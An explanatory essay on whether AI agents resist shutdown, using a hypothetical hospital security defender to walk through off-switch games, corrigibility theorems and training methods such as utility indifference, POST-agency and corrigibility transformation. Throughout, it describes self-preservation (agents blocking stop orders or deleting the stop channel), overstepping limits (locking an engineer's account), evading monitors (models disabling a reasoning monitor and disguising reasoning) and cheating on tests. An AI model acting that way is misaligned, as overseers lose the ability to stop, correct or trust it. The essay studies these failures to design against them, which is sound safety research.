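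A less extreme assumption can also cause trouble in the hospital. The defender may care about patients but disagree with the engineer. If it has examined every log and knows that the engineer has seen only a short summary, the stop order might raise its estimate of the probability of a fault to only 10%. Running is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, well above the 20 for shutdown.

Another weakness in the dog example is that a preference conditional on an order only governs what the agent does after receiving it. An agent that foresees the order could act earlier to prevent anyone from giving it. A dog that always drops things when told to may still learn to eat them out of sight. Thorstad's definition of the problem requires agents not to try to prevent shutdown requests, yet his added step concerns an agent that has already received one. An agent that cared about its operators' wishes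 would probably not hide a fault from them, but obeying orders it has received doesn't show that it cares.

### Could training remove the motive?

Developers could try to violate Thornley's third assumption by training an agent to dislike manipulating its shutdown button. He doubts that this would provide enough assurance. An agent might learn not to block the button physically, but still use misleading arguments to dissuade people from pressing it, or enlist another agent to block it. If developers trained against each method they thought of, the agent might learn a collection of specific aversions instead of a general one. Even a general aversion might be too weak, and could hold throughout training but give way when the agent found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

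Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this aversion only if their agents were already disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. That is a fair answer to someone using the theorem to predict catastrophe, but Thornley is asking when anyone could be confident that an agent will not manipulate its shutdown button. A hospital about to give a defender control of its network needs evidence that the defender won't resist being stopped, and the lack of a good argument that it will resist is not such evidence. Thornley's argument is therefore stronger in this setting.

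Thorstad's criticism works better against a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward that produces ideal behaviour in the situations it met during training. In a new situation, each reward that favours shutdown then has many equally likely counterparts that favour staying on, so resistance becomes very likely. Thorstad compares this to assuming that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes has learned nothing about stealing an albino snake. Modern systems do generalise to new cases, though imperfectly. Thorstad accepts a more modest worry, that current training may include too few shutdown requests. If a defender has rarely received a stop order during an attack, its developers have little evidence of how it will respond to one.

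### Do the premises fit current language models?

Language models may not satisfy several premises of Thornley's theorems. The theorems describe an agent with stable preferences, but a model's choice may change with the wording of the question or the other options listed. Thornley also assumes that an agent never takes an action it likes less than another available one, but most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may obey a stop order in one run and ignore it in the next. A model may also have no settled view on whether a short run with four blocked attacks is better than a long run with three, in which case its preferences are incomplete.

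Nayebi's result applies only to an agent that maximises a reward while it works. Developers use rewards to train language models, but a trained model doesn't necessarily pursue the reward, just as the agent that collected keys was not pursuing the reward for opening chests. Developers also train models to follow instructions, which may make them somewhat averse to evading a stop order, though perhaps not generally or strongly enough to satisfy Thornley.

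A system that violates a premise of these theorems is not necessarily safe. For example, the First Theorem does not cover agents with intransitive preferences, but Thornley sees no reason to think such agents would be easier to shut down. Systems can also ignore stop orders for reasons unrelated to these theorems, such as doubt about who sent them. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current models. They mostly complied, but some kept working after confirming that an order was genuine, citing unfinished tasks.

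The premises may also fit a complete defender better than the language model inside it. A model that answers one question and keeps no memory has little future to protect. If the hospital adds long-term memory, planning software and a standing instruction to keep the network secure for months, the system is closer to Thornley's patient agent.

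## Will a defender defer if it is unsure what its operators want?

The agents in Thornley's theorems have settled preferences, so a stop order gives them no evidence about whether those preferences are right. An agent that is unsure what its operator wants has more reason to leave the off-switch working, because a person who reaches for it may know something the agent does not. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple mathematical model of this idea. Its agent tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is, and treats the person's decision to stop it as evidence that it was about to do harm. The agent is thus designed to respond to a stop order in the way Thorstad says is possible, by changing its beliefs.

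### The off-switch game

The game concerns one action that may be good or bad for the person. The agent moves first and has three options:

1. It takes the action and leaves the person no chance to intervene, for instance by disabling the off-switch.
2. It proposes the action and waits. The person then allows the action or switches the agent off.
3. It switches itself off, which has a value of zero.

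Waiting is *deference*, because the agent lets the person decide instead of acting on its own judgement.

Suppose the hospital's defender is deciding whether to isolate a server that looks infected. Isolation is worth +10 if the server is infected, and −20 if it is clean and the operating theatres are using it. The defender assigns these cases probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the on-call engineer knows which is true.

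- If the defender acts alone, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers to an engineer who always decides correctly, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Deferring is worth 6 more than acting alone because the engineer prevents an expected harm of 6 (0.3 × 20). The defender has reason to defer even without a special respect for the off-switch, because the engineer allows the isolation when it is a good idea and refuses when it would be a mistake by the defender's own standards.

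Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the agent is unsure whether the action is good or bad. They compare the result to a theorem that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by learning something for free.

The defender keeps the off-switch available only because it believes the engineer's decision to use it carries information about whether an isolation is good. If power cuts stopped half of all isolations at random, good and bad alike, remaining exposed to them would be worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the defender, so it would do better to protect its power supply.

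### Why a better detector asks less often

Suppose instead that the engineer decides wrongly 20% of the time, whether the isolation is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4, still much better than acting alone. But if the hospital installs a better detector and 99% of the defender's proposed isolations are right, acting alone becomes worth more than deferring.

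| What the defender does | Isolation right 70% of the time | Isolation right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | 1 | 9.7 |
| Defers to a perfect engineer | 7 | 9.9 |
| Defers to an engineer who errs 20% of the time | 4.4 | 7.88 |

The more capable defender no longer defers to the fallible engineer. It stops asking once it is about 89% sure, and at 99% it would ask only an engineer who erred less than 2% of the time. Asking even a perfect engineer now adds just 0.2, so the defender acts alone if ransomware does more than 0.2 of damage while it waits for an answer. With the old detector, it would have accepted a delay that caused up to 6 of damage.

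The off-switch game belongs to a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine pursues a person's goals while having to infer them. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine three assumptions behind the result: the game is played only once, the person is rational, and asking has no downside. They find that minor changes to these assumptions can make the agent no longer corrigible, but they also describe nearly corrigible agents that may still avoid the worst outcomes. The 99% defender in the hospital example behaves this way. If the penalty for a wrong isolation were 2,000 instead of 20, it would go back to asking the fallible engineer, because deferring would be worth 3.92 and acting alone −10.1.

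Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not regard every refusal to defer as a failure. They think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an unaccompanied toddler an off-switch on the way to preschool, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler would struggle to recognise a fault. By the same reasoning, the hospital benefits when an accurate defender stops consulting an engineer who is often wrong.

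The hospital loses if the 99% figure is wrong. A defender that believes it is right 99% of the time, but is actually right only 70% of the time, will act alone and achieve an average of 1, when asking the fallible engineer would have achieved 4.4. Because it is overconfident, it makes mistakes and skips the check that would have caught them. This is a serious weakness because the hospital has no good way to verify such a figure.

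Designers could make the defender less sure of itself. If the 99% defender believed it was right only 70% of the time, it would go back to asking the fallible engineer, but the average result would fall from 9.7 to 7.88. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations, where an agent was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from extra doubt grew when the agent had more actions to choose from, which suggests the loss would be greater for a defender managing a whole network.

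### How good does the operator have to be?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for the advantage of deferring over the next best option, Δ, when the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

Δ = σ² × *S* − |μ| × *P*

Here μ is the value the agent expects from the action, and σ² is the variance of its beliefs, which measures its uncertainty. *S* is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value increases. *P* is the probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess. An agent therefore defers when it is very unsure and the person responds to real differences in value, but stops deferring when it has a strong opinion and expects the person to overrule it often.

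To apply the formula, they assume a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. In one version, the engineer would refuse a good isolation worth +10 about 12% of the time, but approve a disastrous one worth −20 only about 2% of the time. This is a generous view of human error, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made its mistake when lives depended on the decision.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) consider both the bell curve and this pattern of errors unrealistic. They work out what the agent will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and show that its choice depends on only five statistics. In principle a hospital could estimate these statistics for its own staff and defender, but the defender acts on its beliefs about the engineer, which may be wrong.

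### What if the defender misunderstands its operator?

A defender that is unsure what its operators want can still leave out preferences that matter or include ones that don't. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied robots that estimate a person's preferences from that person's orders. A robot obeyed less than it should have when its model left out something the person cared about, and obeyed more when the model included irrelevant considerations.

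Suppose the defender's model of the hospital includes stolen data and lost office hours, but not whether a machine is monitoring a patient. An engineer refuses to let it isolate an infected machine in intensive care. Because its model omits patient monitoring, the defender cannot attribute the refusal to concern for the patient, so it concludes that the engineer makes poor decisions. Each refusal makes the defender less likely to follow the next order, even though the engineer is right every time, and after a few refusals it may stop asking.

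Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect the problem. A robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, should nearly always obey a person's first order. If it is inclined to disobey that order, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient. The test takes little effort, but it would not catch every omission. The engineer's first order might concern an ordinary laptop, and the patient's absence from the model might not matter until months later.

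They do not conclude that robots should always obey, since a robot with a perfect model of the person's preferences can do better than one that follows every order. But the hospital cannot confirm that its defender has such a model. If the defender disobeys, the engineer cannot easily tell whether it understands the hospital better than they do or has left the patient out of its model.

Ryan Carey raised a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). The first version of an advanced system will probably contain errors, and people need to be able to redirect it despite them. In the off-switch game, the agent defers because of its beliefs and its model of human preferences, so an error in either can stop it from deferring. According to *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Carey wants systems that follow shutdown commands under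 weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly. In the hospital, a short program might withdraw the defender's permissions whenever the engineer orders it to stop, whatever the defender believes about the engineer's judgement, so the design would not depend on the defender being uncertain.

The philosopher Sven Neth gives two other reasons for doubt in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). An agent might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not learn what people actually prefer. The theorem about free information covers agents that maximise expected value. A defender that instead judged each option by its worst possible outcome would not ask the fallible engineer, who might approve a harmful isolation. It would leave the server alone and let the ransomware spread. Even a defender that wanted to learn could not tell from a refusal alone whether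 the engineer was thinking of the patients or had misread the screen.

A defender may also be able to learn what the operator wants without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about the goal. If the agent had other sources, it might disable its off-switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. The hospital's defender could check the theatre schedule to see whether anyone needs the server. This check is desirable if the defender still asks the engineer afterwards, but not if it locks the engineer out while it checks.

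### A version with an attacker

The original game has nobody trying to make things go wrong. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extended it at the Alan Turing Institute, with the defence of computer networks as one of their motivations. Their game has three players:

- The attacker chooses between two moves. It knows the payoffs, but does not know that a person is advising the defender.
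- The defender chooses between two moves of its own or asks the person. It is unsure of the payoffs.
- The person knows the payoffs and has seen the attacker's move. If asked, they choose the defender's better move with probability *p* and the worse one otherwise.

Under their Theorem 1, the defender asks only if asking has a higher expected value than either of its two moves. Each comparison depends on how much the choice of move matters, how likely the defender thinks each attacker move is, and how reliable it thinks the person is.

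- With a fully rational person on the defender's side (*p* = 1), uncertainty about which move pays better against each attacker move is enough to make the defender ask.
- With a person who chooses at random (*p* = 0.5), asking is never better than the defender's best move.
- With a person who always chooses the worse move (*p* = 0), the defender never has an incentive to ask.

For example, suppose an intruder is heading for either the laboratory or the pharmacy, and the defender thinks both equally likely. Isolating the right department is worth +10 and isolating the wrong one is worth −10. If the defender guesses, the expected value is 0. If it asks an engineer, the expected value is +10 when the engineer always picks the right department, 0 when the engineer answers at random, and −10 when the engineer always picks the wrong one.

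In this example the defender knows exactly what the hospital wants and asks only because the engineer can see where the intruder is going. Dable-Heath and colleagues assume that the person can see this, but a real engineer usually cannot. Much of what the engineer knows about the intruder comes from the defender's own alerts. Without a separate view of the network, the engineer would also be guessing between the laboratory and the pharmacy, and asking would be worth 0.

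A real engineer may still know things that the defender does not, such as which department could manage on paper for an hour. That knowledge is about what the hospital values, which was the original reason for asking. The attacker version makes deference look more attractive than it is, because the person in it understands both the hospital and the attack.

Some of its other assumptions also fit network defence poorly. Intruders are likely to expect someone to be on call, and may strike when that person is slow to answer. Dable-Heath and colleagues averaged their results over many kinds of game, including one called "no conflict", which is a poor model of a break-in.

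They expect the defender to defer less when there are more attackers and more possible moves, because it learns less from the person's answer. A defender that asks about everything would no longer be autonomous, and they leave open how to make it ask only in critical cases. They also warn that defenders that learn on the job might "learn their way out" of deferring. As a defender learns what the hospital wants from the engineer's answers, it has less reason to ask again.

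In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would each defer alone still defer when they interact. They might not, because each may lose by waiting if it expects another to act first. For example, if two hospitals' defenders compete for the same emergency backup capacity, either could lose it to the other while waiting for its engineer. A national system of linked defenders, such as Britain's planned Cyber Shield, could create many situations like this.

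### When each side knows something the other does not

A hospital could try to restore deference by giving the engineer more information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail when the agent and the person each see only part of the situation, even if they share a goal and the person is perfectly rational.

At one extreme, the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows, so the agent can always defer without loss. At the other, the agent knows everything relevant that the person knows and never needs to defer. A defender therefore has no reason to ask an engineer who only repeats what they read in its alerts.

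The harder cases lie in between. In one example, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Person's system | Old code | New code |
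|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person cannot tell which code it has. The person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the pair's average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Old code can do little harm, while new code might crash the computer. When the assistant does ask, the person knows that the code is new.

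In this example, the assistant could do even better by telling the person which code it has. The person would then approve only the two combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant could ask every time. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But they also show that a limited increase in what an agent can communicate may make it defer less. In one construction, adding one possible message makes an agent that always waited almost never wait.

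Telling the person more can have the same effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person knows the full number, the assistant runs one kind of code without asking. The full number lets the person recognise the one disastrous combination of version and code, but only if they also know which kind of code the assistant has. The assistant conveys this by asking about only one kind. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, while the assistant asks less often.

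A better dashboard might therefore lead the hospital's defender to consult its engineer less often. In Garber and colleagues' model, the extra information still never lowers the payoff when both sides play optimally. But the best joint plan can be very hard to compute, and people may not think about what a question implies. If the engineer draws no conclusion from the defender's choice to ask, giving the engineer more information can make the outcome worse. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking carries no penalty and that both sides want the same thing. A hospital that doubts its defender's goals would want it to ask even when asking is unnecessary in the model.

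### When can more autonomy not harm the operator?

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a layer of control around an existing agent without retraining it. The method does not rely on the agent being unsure of people's preferences. At each step, the layer chooses to *play*, which lets the agent carry out its next action, or to *ask*, while the person simultaneously chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*. If the layer asks and the person oversees, the person can change the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

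Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the agent can act on its own more often without harming the person. First, the two must be in a *Markov potential game*, where any change in one side's behaviour alters its own payoff by the same amount as it alters a shared score. Each side's payoff is then the shared score plus a remainder that depends only on what the other side does. Second, the person's remainder must not fall when the agent acts on its own instead of asking. Overman and Bayati call this the "ask-burden" assumption, because it means that people do not benefit from questions for their own sake.

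To follow the proof, suppose the defender gains 3 by isolating a laptop without asking. The shared score must then rise by 3 too. If this also saves the engineer 1 unit of time, the hospital gains 4. But if asking the engineer is instead worth 5 to the hospital, perhaps because questions keep the engineer in practice, the hospital loses 2. Bainbridge's work on automated plants suggests that this benefit can be real, so the ask-burden assumption may fail in a hospital that depends on its engineers' skills.

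The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, so that whatever benefits one benefits the other. In one experiment, both lose 50 for an unsafe action, 0.1 for each question and 0.1 each time the person oversees. If only the next step counts, asking is worthwhile whenever the probability that it prevents an unsafe action is above 0.2 / 50, or 0.4%. But this version of the theorem assumes that the defender's goals match the hospital's, which is what the hospital has difficulty establishing.

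Overman and Bayati also describe a version with different rewards, where the person can only approve an action or shut the system down. They assume the person values the action going ahead at least as much as the agent does. This excludes the case that matters most to the hospital, where the defender wants to isolate a server and the hospital does not.

They show that the guarantee weakens gradually if the rewards differ only slightly. Suppose each side's reward differs from a shared one by at most 0.1 per step, and each step counts for 99% as much as the one before. A change that benefits the agent could then reduce the person's total reward by up to 4 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 40. Small differences can add up over a long period, so this limit is a weak assurance for a defender that runs for months.

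Overman and Bayati tested the approach on 144 simulated office tasks in which a request left out something important, such as how long a guest's access to a smart lock should last. Two copies of a language model learned the roles of agent and person. On tasks not used in training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The simulated person oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

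These results show that a model can learn to ask selectively when it is rewarded for doing so. They are weak evidence about human supervisors, because a language model played the person, and the simulation guaranteed a safe result whenever the agent asked and the person oversaw it. A real engineer woken at three in the morning may fail to prevent harm.

The game also gives the person no way to intervene when the agent chooses to play. Overman and Bayati deliberately excluded intervention to model situations where forcing it is impractical and to study what makes an agent ask voluntarily. If the hospital's defender wrongly learned that isolating a server in intensive care was safe, the isolation would go ahead even if the engineer chose to oversee.

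## Can resistance to shutdown be designed out, and at what cost?

A defender that defers to its engineer because it is unsure may stop deferring once it grows confident. Several other designs try to remove the motive to resist shutdown, regardless of what the defender thinks of its engineer's judgement. They change what the defender is rewarded for or what it learns from interruptions. Most come with a proof and some with experiments, but the experiments use toy worlds and short prompts rather than real computer networks.

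### Compensating the agent for being stopped

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed *utility indifference* in 2010. The designer adds a correction to the agent's goal so that its expected value is the same whether it is shut down or carries on. The hospital defender valued running at 100 and being stopped at 20, so the correction adds 80 whenever the engineer stops it. Its expected value is then 100, whatever the chance of a stop order. If interfering with the engineer reduces that value by even 1, the defender does better to leave the engineer alone. It also gains nothing by provoking a stop order. The correction must change with the value of running, so if that value rises to 130, the correction must rise to 110.

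The weakness is that the agent no longer cares whether the stop mechanism works. Soares and colleagues showed in *Corrigibility* that an indifferent agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely, as *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) notes. Suppose the hospital's defender runs short of memory and considers deleting the small program that receives stop orders. Deletion would free memory and, by the defender's own criteria, have no downside. The defender might then be willing to stop but unable to receive the order. The correction also cancels the benefit of preparing for shutdown, so the defender has no reason to brief the backup that will replace it.

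### Learning that disregards interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) examines what an agent learns when people interrupt it during training. Suppose engineers watch the hospital's defender by day and cut short half of its investigations, but leave it alone at night. A daytime investigation is worth 10 if it finishes and nothing if it doesn't. A night-time one is worth 7, because fewer staff are around to confirm what it finds. A defender that values each choice by the average reward that followed it will value daytime investigations at 5 and learn to wait until night, avoiding supervision even though nobody taught it to.

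Some learning methods avoid this mistake. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as if the best available action came next, even if an engineer forced a different one. It would therefore value the daytime investigation at 10, the same as without an interruption. Another standard method, SARSA, needs a modification to get the same result.

Thornley and colleagues describe an independent test of this design from 2017, in which Jan Leike and others trained two agents in a *gridworld*, a small simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed its own shutdown, but A2C, which directly strengthens whatever behaviour has earned reward, learned to resist. The design's guarantee does not extend to *policy gradient* methods, the family that includes A2C. This is a serious limitation because developers also use these methods to train language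 models.

Even where the method works, it ensures only that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown. The agent might still generalise badly and resist shutdown on a real network. Hudson (2026) adds in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the theory leaves the agent and the shutdown signals out of the world the agent reasons about. That assumption hardly fits a network defender, which is supposed to watch both the server it runs on and the engineer's console.

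### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The theorems about agents that manipulate their shutdown buttons assume complete preferences, which rank any two prospects. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents that violate this assumption by having preferences only between histories of the same length, where a history is everything that happens up to shutdown. Trained this way, the defender would prefer blocking four attacks before a midnight shutdown to blocking three. It would have no preference between blocking three before a midnight shutdown and blocking four before a shutdown on Friday.

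Here, an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and has "no preference" between options if it chooses at random. Thornley doesn't expect the agent to choose at random between obeying a stop order and ignoring it, which would be alarming in a hospital, because on a real network no choice settles exactly when the defender will stop. Each choice only changes the odds. He proves that, under some further conditions, an agent trained in this way would ignore those odds and consider only how well each option does for each possible stopping time.

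Suppose an engineer is equally likely to stop the defender tonight or let it run all week. The defender could cut the chance of a stop tonight to 10% by interfering, but that would use computing time it needs for its work.

| The defender's choice | Value if stopped tonight | Value if it runs all week | Expected value | Sum that ignores the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the engineer alone | 10 | 100 | 55 | 110 |
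| Interferes | 8 | 97 | 88.1 | 105 |

An ordinary agent interferes with the engineer because doing so maximises expected value. Thornley's agent decides by comparing the entries in the last column, so it leaves the engineer alone. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change when they will die, and so uses no resources trying to change it.

The example assumes that interfering with shutdown reduces what the defender can achieve for each stopping time. If it didn't, the sums would be equal and the defender might interfere at random. Thornley and colleagues assume that resisting shutdown always involves some loss, which seems plausible when the defender has to struggle with an alert security team but less so when it already controls the engineer's account.

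Hudson objects that such an agent can give too much weight to a tiny chance that it will keep running after a stop order. Suppose the engineer has ordered the defender to stop, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will keep running. Writing handover notes is worth 10 if it stops and 90 if it doesn't, while preparing for next week's work is worth 5 if it stops and 100 if it doesn't. The defender weights the two cases equally, so the notes total 100 and the preparation totals 105. It therefore prepares for next week, although it will almost certainly be off. Developers could weight the cases unequally, but they would have to choose the weights before anyone knew whether a stop order was coming.

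### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues train for this pattern with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length. They place an agent in the same gridworld many times. It collects coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The reward for a coin worth *c* is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, *i* counts the current run, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has made four long runs in a row gets its next reward multiplied by 0.81 for another long run and by about 1.23 for a short one. It would do well to alternate, but it cannot remember its earlier runs, so the best it can do is choose the length at random and then collect as much as that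 length allows. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected reward does this.

*Neutrality* is scored from 0 to 1. With two lengths to choose between, an agent that always chooses the same length scores 0, and an agent that chooses as if by a fair coin flip scores 1. In the first gridworld, agents trained with the new reward scored 0.99, compared with 0.20 for agents trained with an ordinary reward. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 variants of designs the networks had never seen. Neutrality fell to about 0.75 for agents trained with the new reward, but ordinary agents scored 0.

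Choosing at random between coins is very different from leaving an engineer alone, so Cullen and colleagues gave a small language model 100 prompts in which it could earn more by influencing a human overseer. The model did so 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after training for neutrality. Because 47% is close to chance, the result doesn't show whether the model had become unwilling to influence people or was just choosing more randomly.

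A later account of the work, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a better test. Each of 500 prompts gave two language models a way to raise the chance that shutdown would come later. Using it raised the expected score but lowered the score for every possible shutdown time, as in the hospital table.

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
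| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

More randomness would have moved these probabilities towards 50%, but they moved past 50% or away from it, so the models had learned something closer to Thornley's condition. This result is more impressive because the training contained no prompts of this kind. However, Llama overgeneralized and became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every stopping time. A model that still interferes in 23% or 30% of cases also should not be trusted with an off-switch.

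A neutral defender would create helper programs if doing so looked worthwhile for every stopping time, and the approach doesn't guarantee that those helpers would be neutral. *Towards shutdownable agents* argues that this is less worrying because exact copies of a neutral agent are also neutral, and because the agent won't sacrifice anything extra to create helpers in secret.

### Ranking obedience above the task

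Nayebi's separate, ranked rewards correspond to five objectives, in this order:

1. waiting for the human's decision;
2. preserving the human's access to the off-switch;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding actions that close off future options;
5. doing the task.

Numerical weights enforce the ranking. If the task can be worth anything from −10 to +10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions in the most favourable case. A defender that acts without waiting changes its first score from +1 to −1 and loses 2 × 43 = 86 points. It can gain at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 points on truthfulness, caution and the task together, so acting alone lowers its total score, however serious the emergency.

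Nayebi proves that in a one-step version of the off-switch game, the best policy is always to wait when waiting is possible. This holds however confident the defender is, however information is divided between the defender and the engineer, and even if the engineer makes mistakes. The result therefore avoids the odd cases in which the defender asks a better-informed engineer fewer questions.

To get this certainty, the hospital gives up the speed it bought the defender for. If ransomware strikes while the engineer is asleep, the defender waits and the patient records may be lost. The hospital could treat its table of permitted actions as an answer given in advance, so that isolating a laptop would not count as acting without the engineer. The theorem does not cover that arrangement, and the defender would have to judge for itself which cases the permission applies to.

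The second objective is meant to correct the flaw in utility indifference, but its formal version is weaker than its name suggests. In the one-step model, the switch counts as working if the defender ends up in an "off" state after waiting and receiving a stop order. The model defines every state that results from such an order as "off", so the switch always counts as working. Under a stricter test, a defender that repaired a broken switch would lose points, because the objective penalises any change in the switch's condition.

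Nayebi also proves a bound on how often an agent can fail when it has learned its objectives imperfectly. With the weights above, an error of only 0.01 in a total score that can reach 75 allows a failure probability of up to 9%. Spacing the weights further apart lowers this bound, provided the errors do not grow with the weights. Nayebi separately proves that corrigible behaviour does not guarantee good results.

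### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's *corrigibility transformation* takes almost any goal and produces a version that accepts changes, including shutdown. It first gives the agent a way to refuse changes without losing anything. The agent then has no reason to spend effort preventing an order to change or shut down, so refusal is the only form of resistance the designer still has to remove.

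The method removes resistance to shutdown by changing how the agent is rewarded. Before the agent acts, it receives a reward equal to the long-run value it predicts for that action if it were to refuse all changes. It gets this reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting. Because the agent cares only about this immediate reward, it has no reason to resist shutdown to protect future rewards.

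Suppose the hospital's defender can start work on an infection immediately or lock the engineer's account first. Working without interruption is worth 100, and locking the account subtracts 5. If the defender leaves the account alone and accepts stop orders, the chance of receiving one reduces the expected value to 60.

| The defender's choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
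|---|---|---|
| Works directly, refuses stop orders | 100 | 100 |
| Works directly, accepts stop orders | 60 | 101 |
| Locks the account first, refuses stop orders | 95 | 95 |
| Locks the account first, accepts any that arrive | 95 | 96 |

The defender does best under its original goal by refusing to stop, but after the transformation it does best by working directly and stopping when told to, which is what the hospital wants.

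Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until somebody requests a change, and that no other corrigible goal can do better. The agent also lets people interrupt an action halfway through. These results require that the original goal does not include self-preservation as an end in itself, and that the same action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent holds. An extended version penalises the creation of incorrigible agents but needs a list of the actions that would create them.

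The transformation shares a weakness with utility indifference. The defender plans as if it will refuse every change, so it has no reason to protect the means of changing it. If locking the account had no downside for the defender, it might be as likely to lock it as not, so Hudson advises designers to make sure that disrupting the channel always has a downside for the agent. He also acknowledges that an agent may block its own shutdown as an unintended side effect of other work.

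In his first gridworld experiment, an agent had to cross squares that might send it a shutdown signal. Some signals came through a channel its designers had approved and others through an unapproved one, and the agent was supposed to disable only the unapproved channel. Transformed agents usually did this, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did. In a second gridworld, where agents had to accept a new goal, giving them a large reward for accepting worked nearly as well, but it also led them to go out of their way to trigger the change.

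Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitoring model read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt set passing the tests as the goal and mentioned a way to disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

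They still cheated in 92% of cases, as expected, because the method makes an agent accept correction without improving its goal. A hospital defender of this kind might still pursue a bad plan, but it would do so where the engineer could see it. The experiment provides less evidence about training, because the models were following a description of the goal in their instructions. A model that ignores instructions under pressure could ignore that description too.

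### Would such a defender protect itself?

An intruder who can switch off the hospital's autonomous security system no longer needs to hide from it. The system therefore has to resist shutdown by intruders but accept it from operators. If designers remove its goal of staying on altogether, it will stop resisting intruders as well as operators.

Thornley's agents show the problem most clearly, because they ignore the odds of every kind of shutdown. Suppose an intruder has an even chance of shutting down the defender tonight. The defender could remove that danger by hardening its own server, but this would lower the value of the result by 1 no matter when it stops. If running all week is worth 100 and stopping tonight is worth 10, an ordinary agent expects to gain 0.5 × 90 − 1 = 44 by hardening the server. The neutral defender counts only the loss of 1, so it does nothing. It would still expel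 the intruder to protect the patient records, since that improves the result no matter when it stops. Doing so might also keep it running, but it wouldn't count that as a reason to act.

Under utility indifference, the defender's behavior depends on which events trigger the compensation. If it receives its 80 only when the engineer uses the official stop command, it still has a motive to resist an intruder who deletes its files, but it won't resist one who obtains that command. Interruptible learning likewise works only for the interruptions that the designers chose to disregard in training.

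Hudson's design addresses the problem directly by defining corrigibility only in terms of changes that arrive through designated channels. The defender can resist all other changes, as Hudson's agents did when they disabled the unapproved signal. This is the closest match to what the hospital needs, but an intruder who steals the engineer's credentials can use the channel to give a stop order that the defender will accept. Hudson warns that designers must take care over who may use such channels and for which changes.

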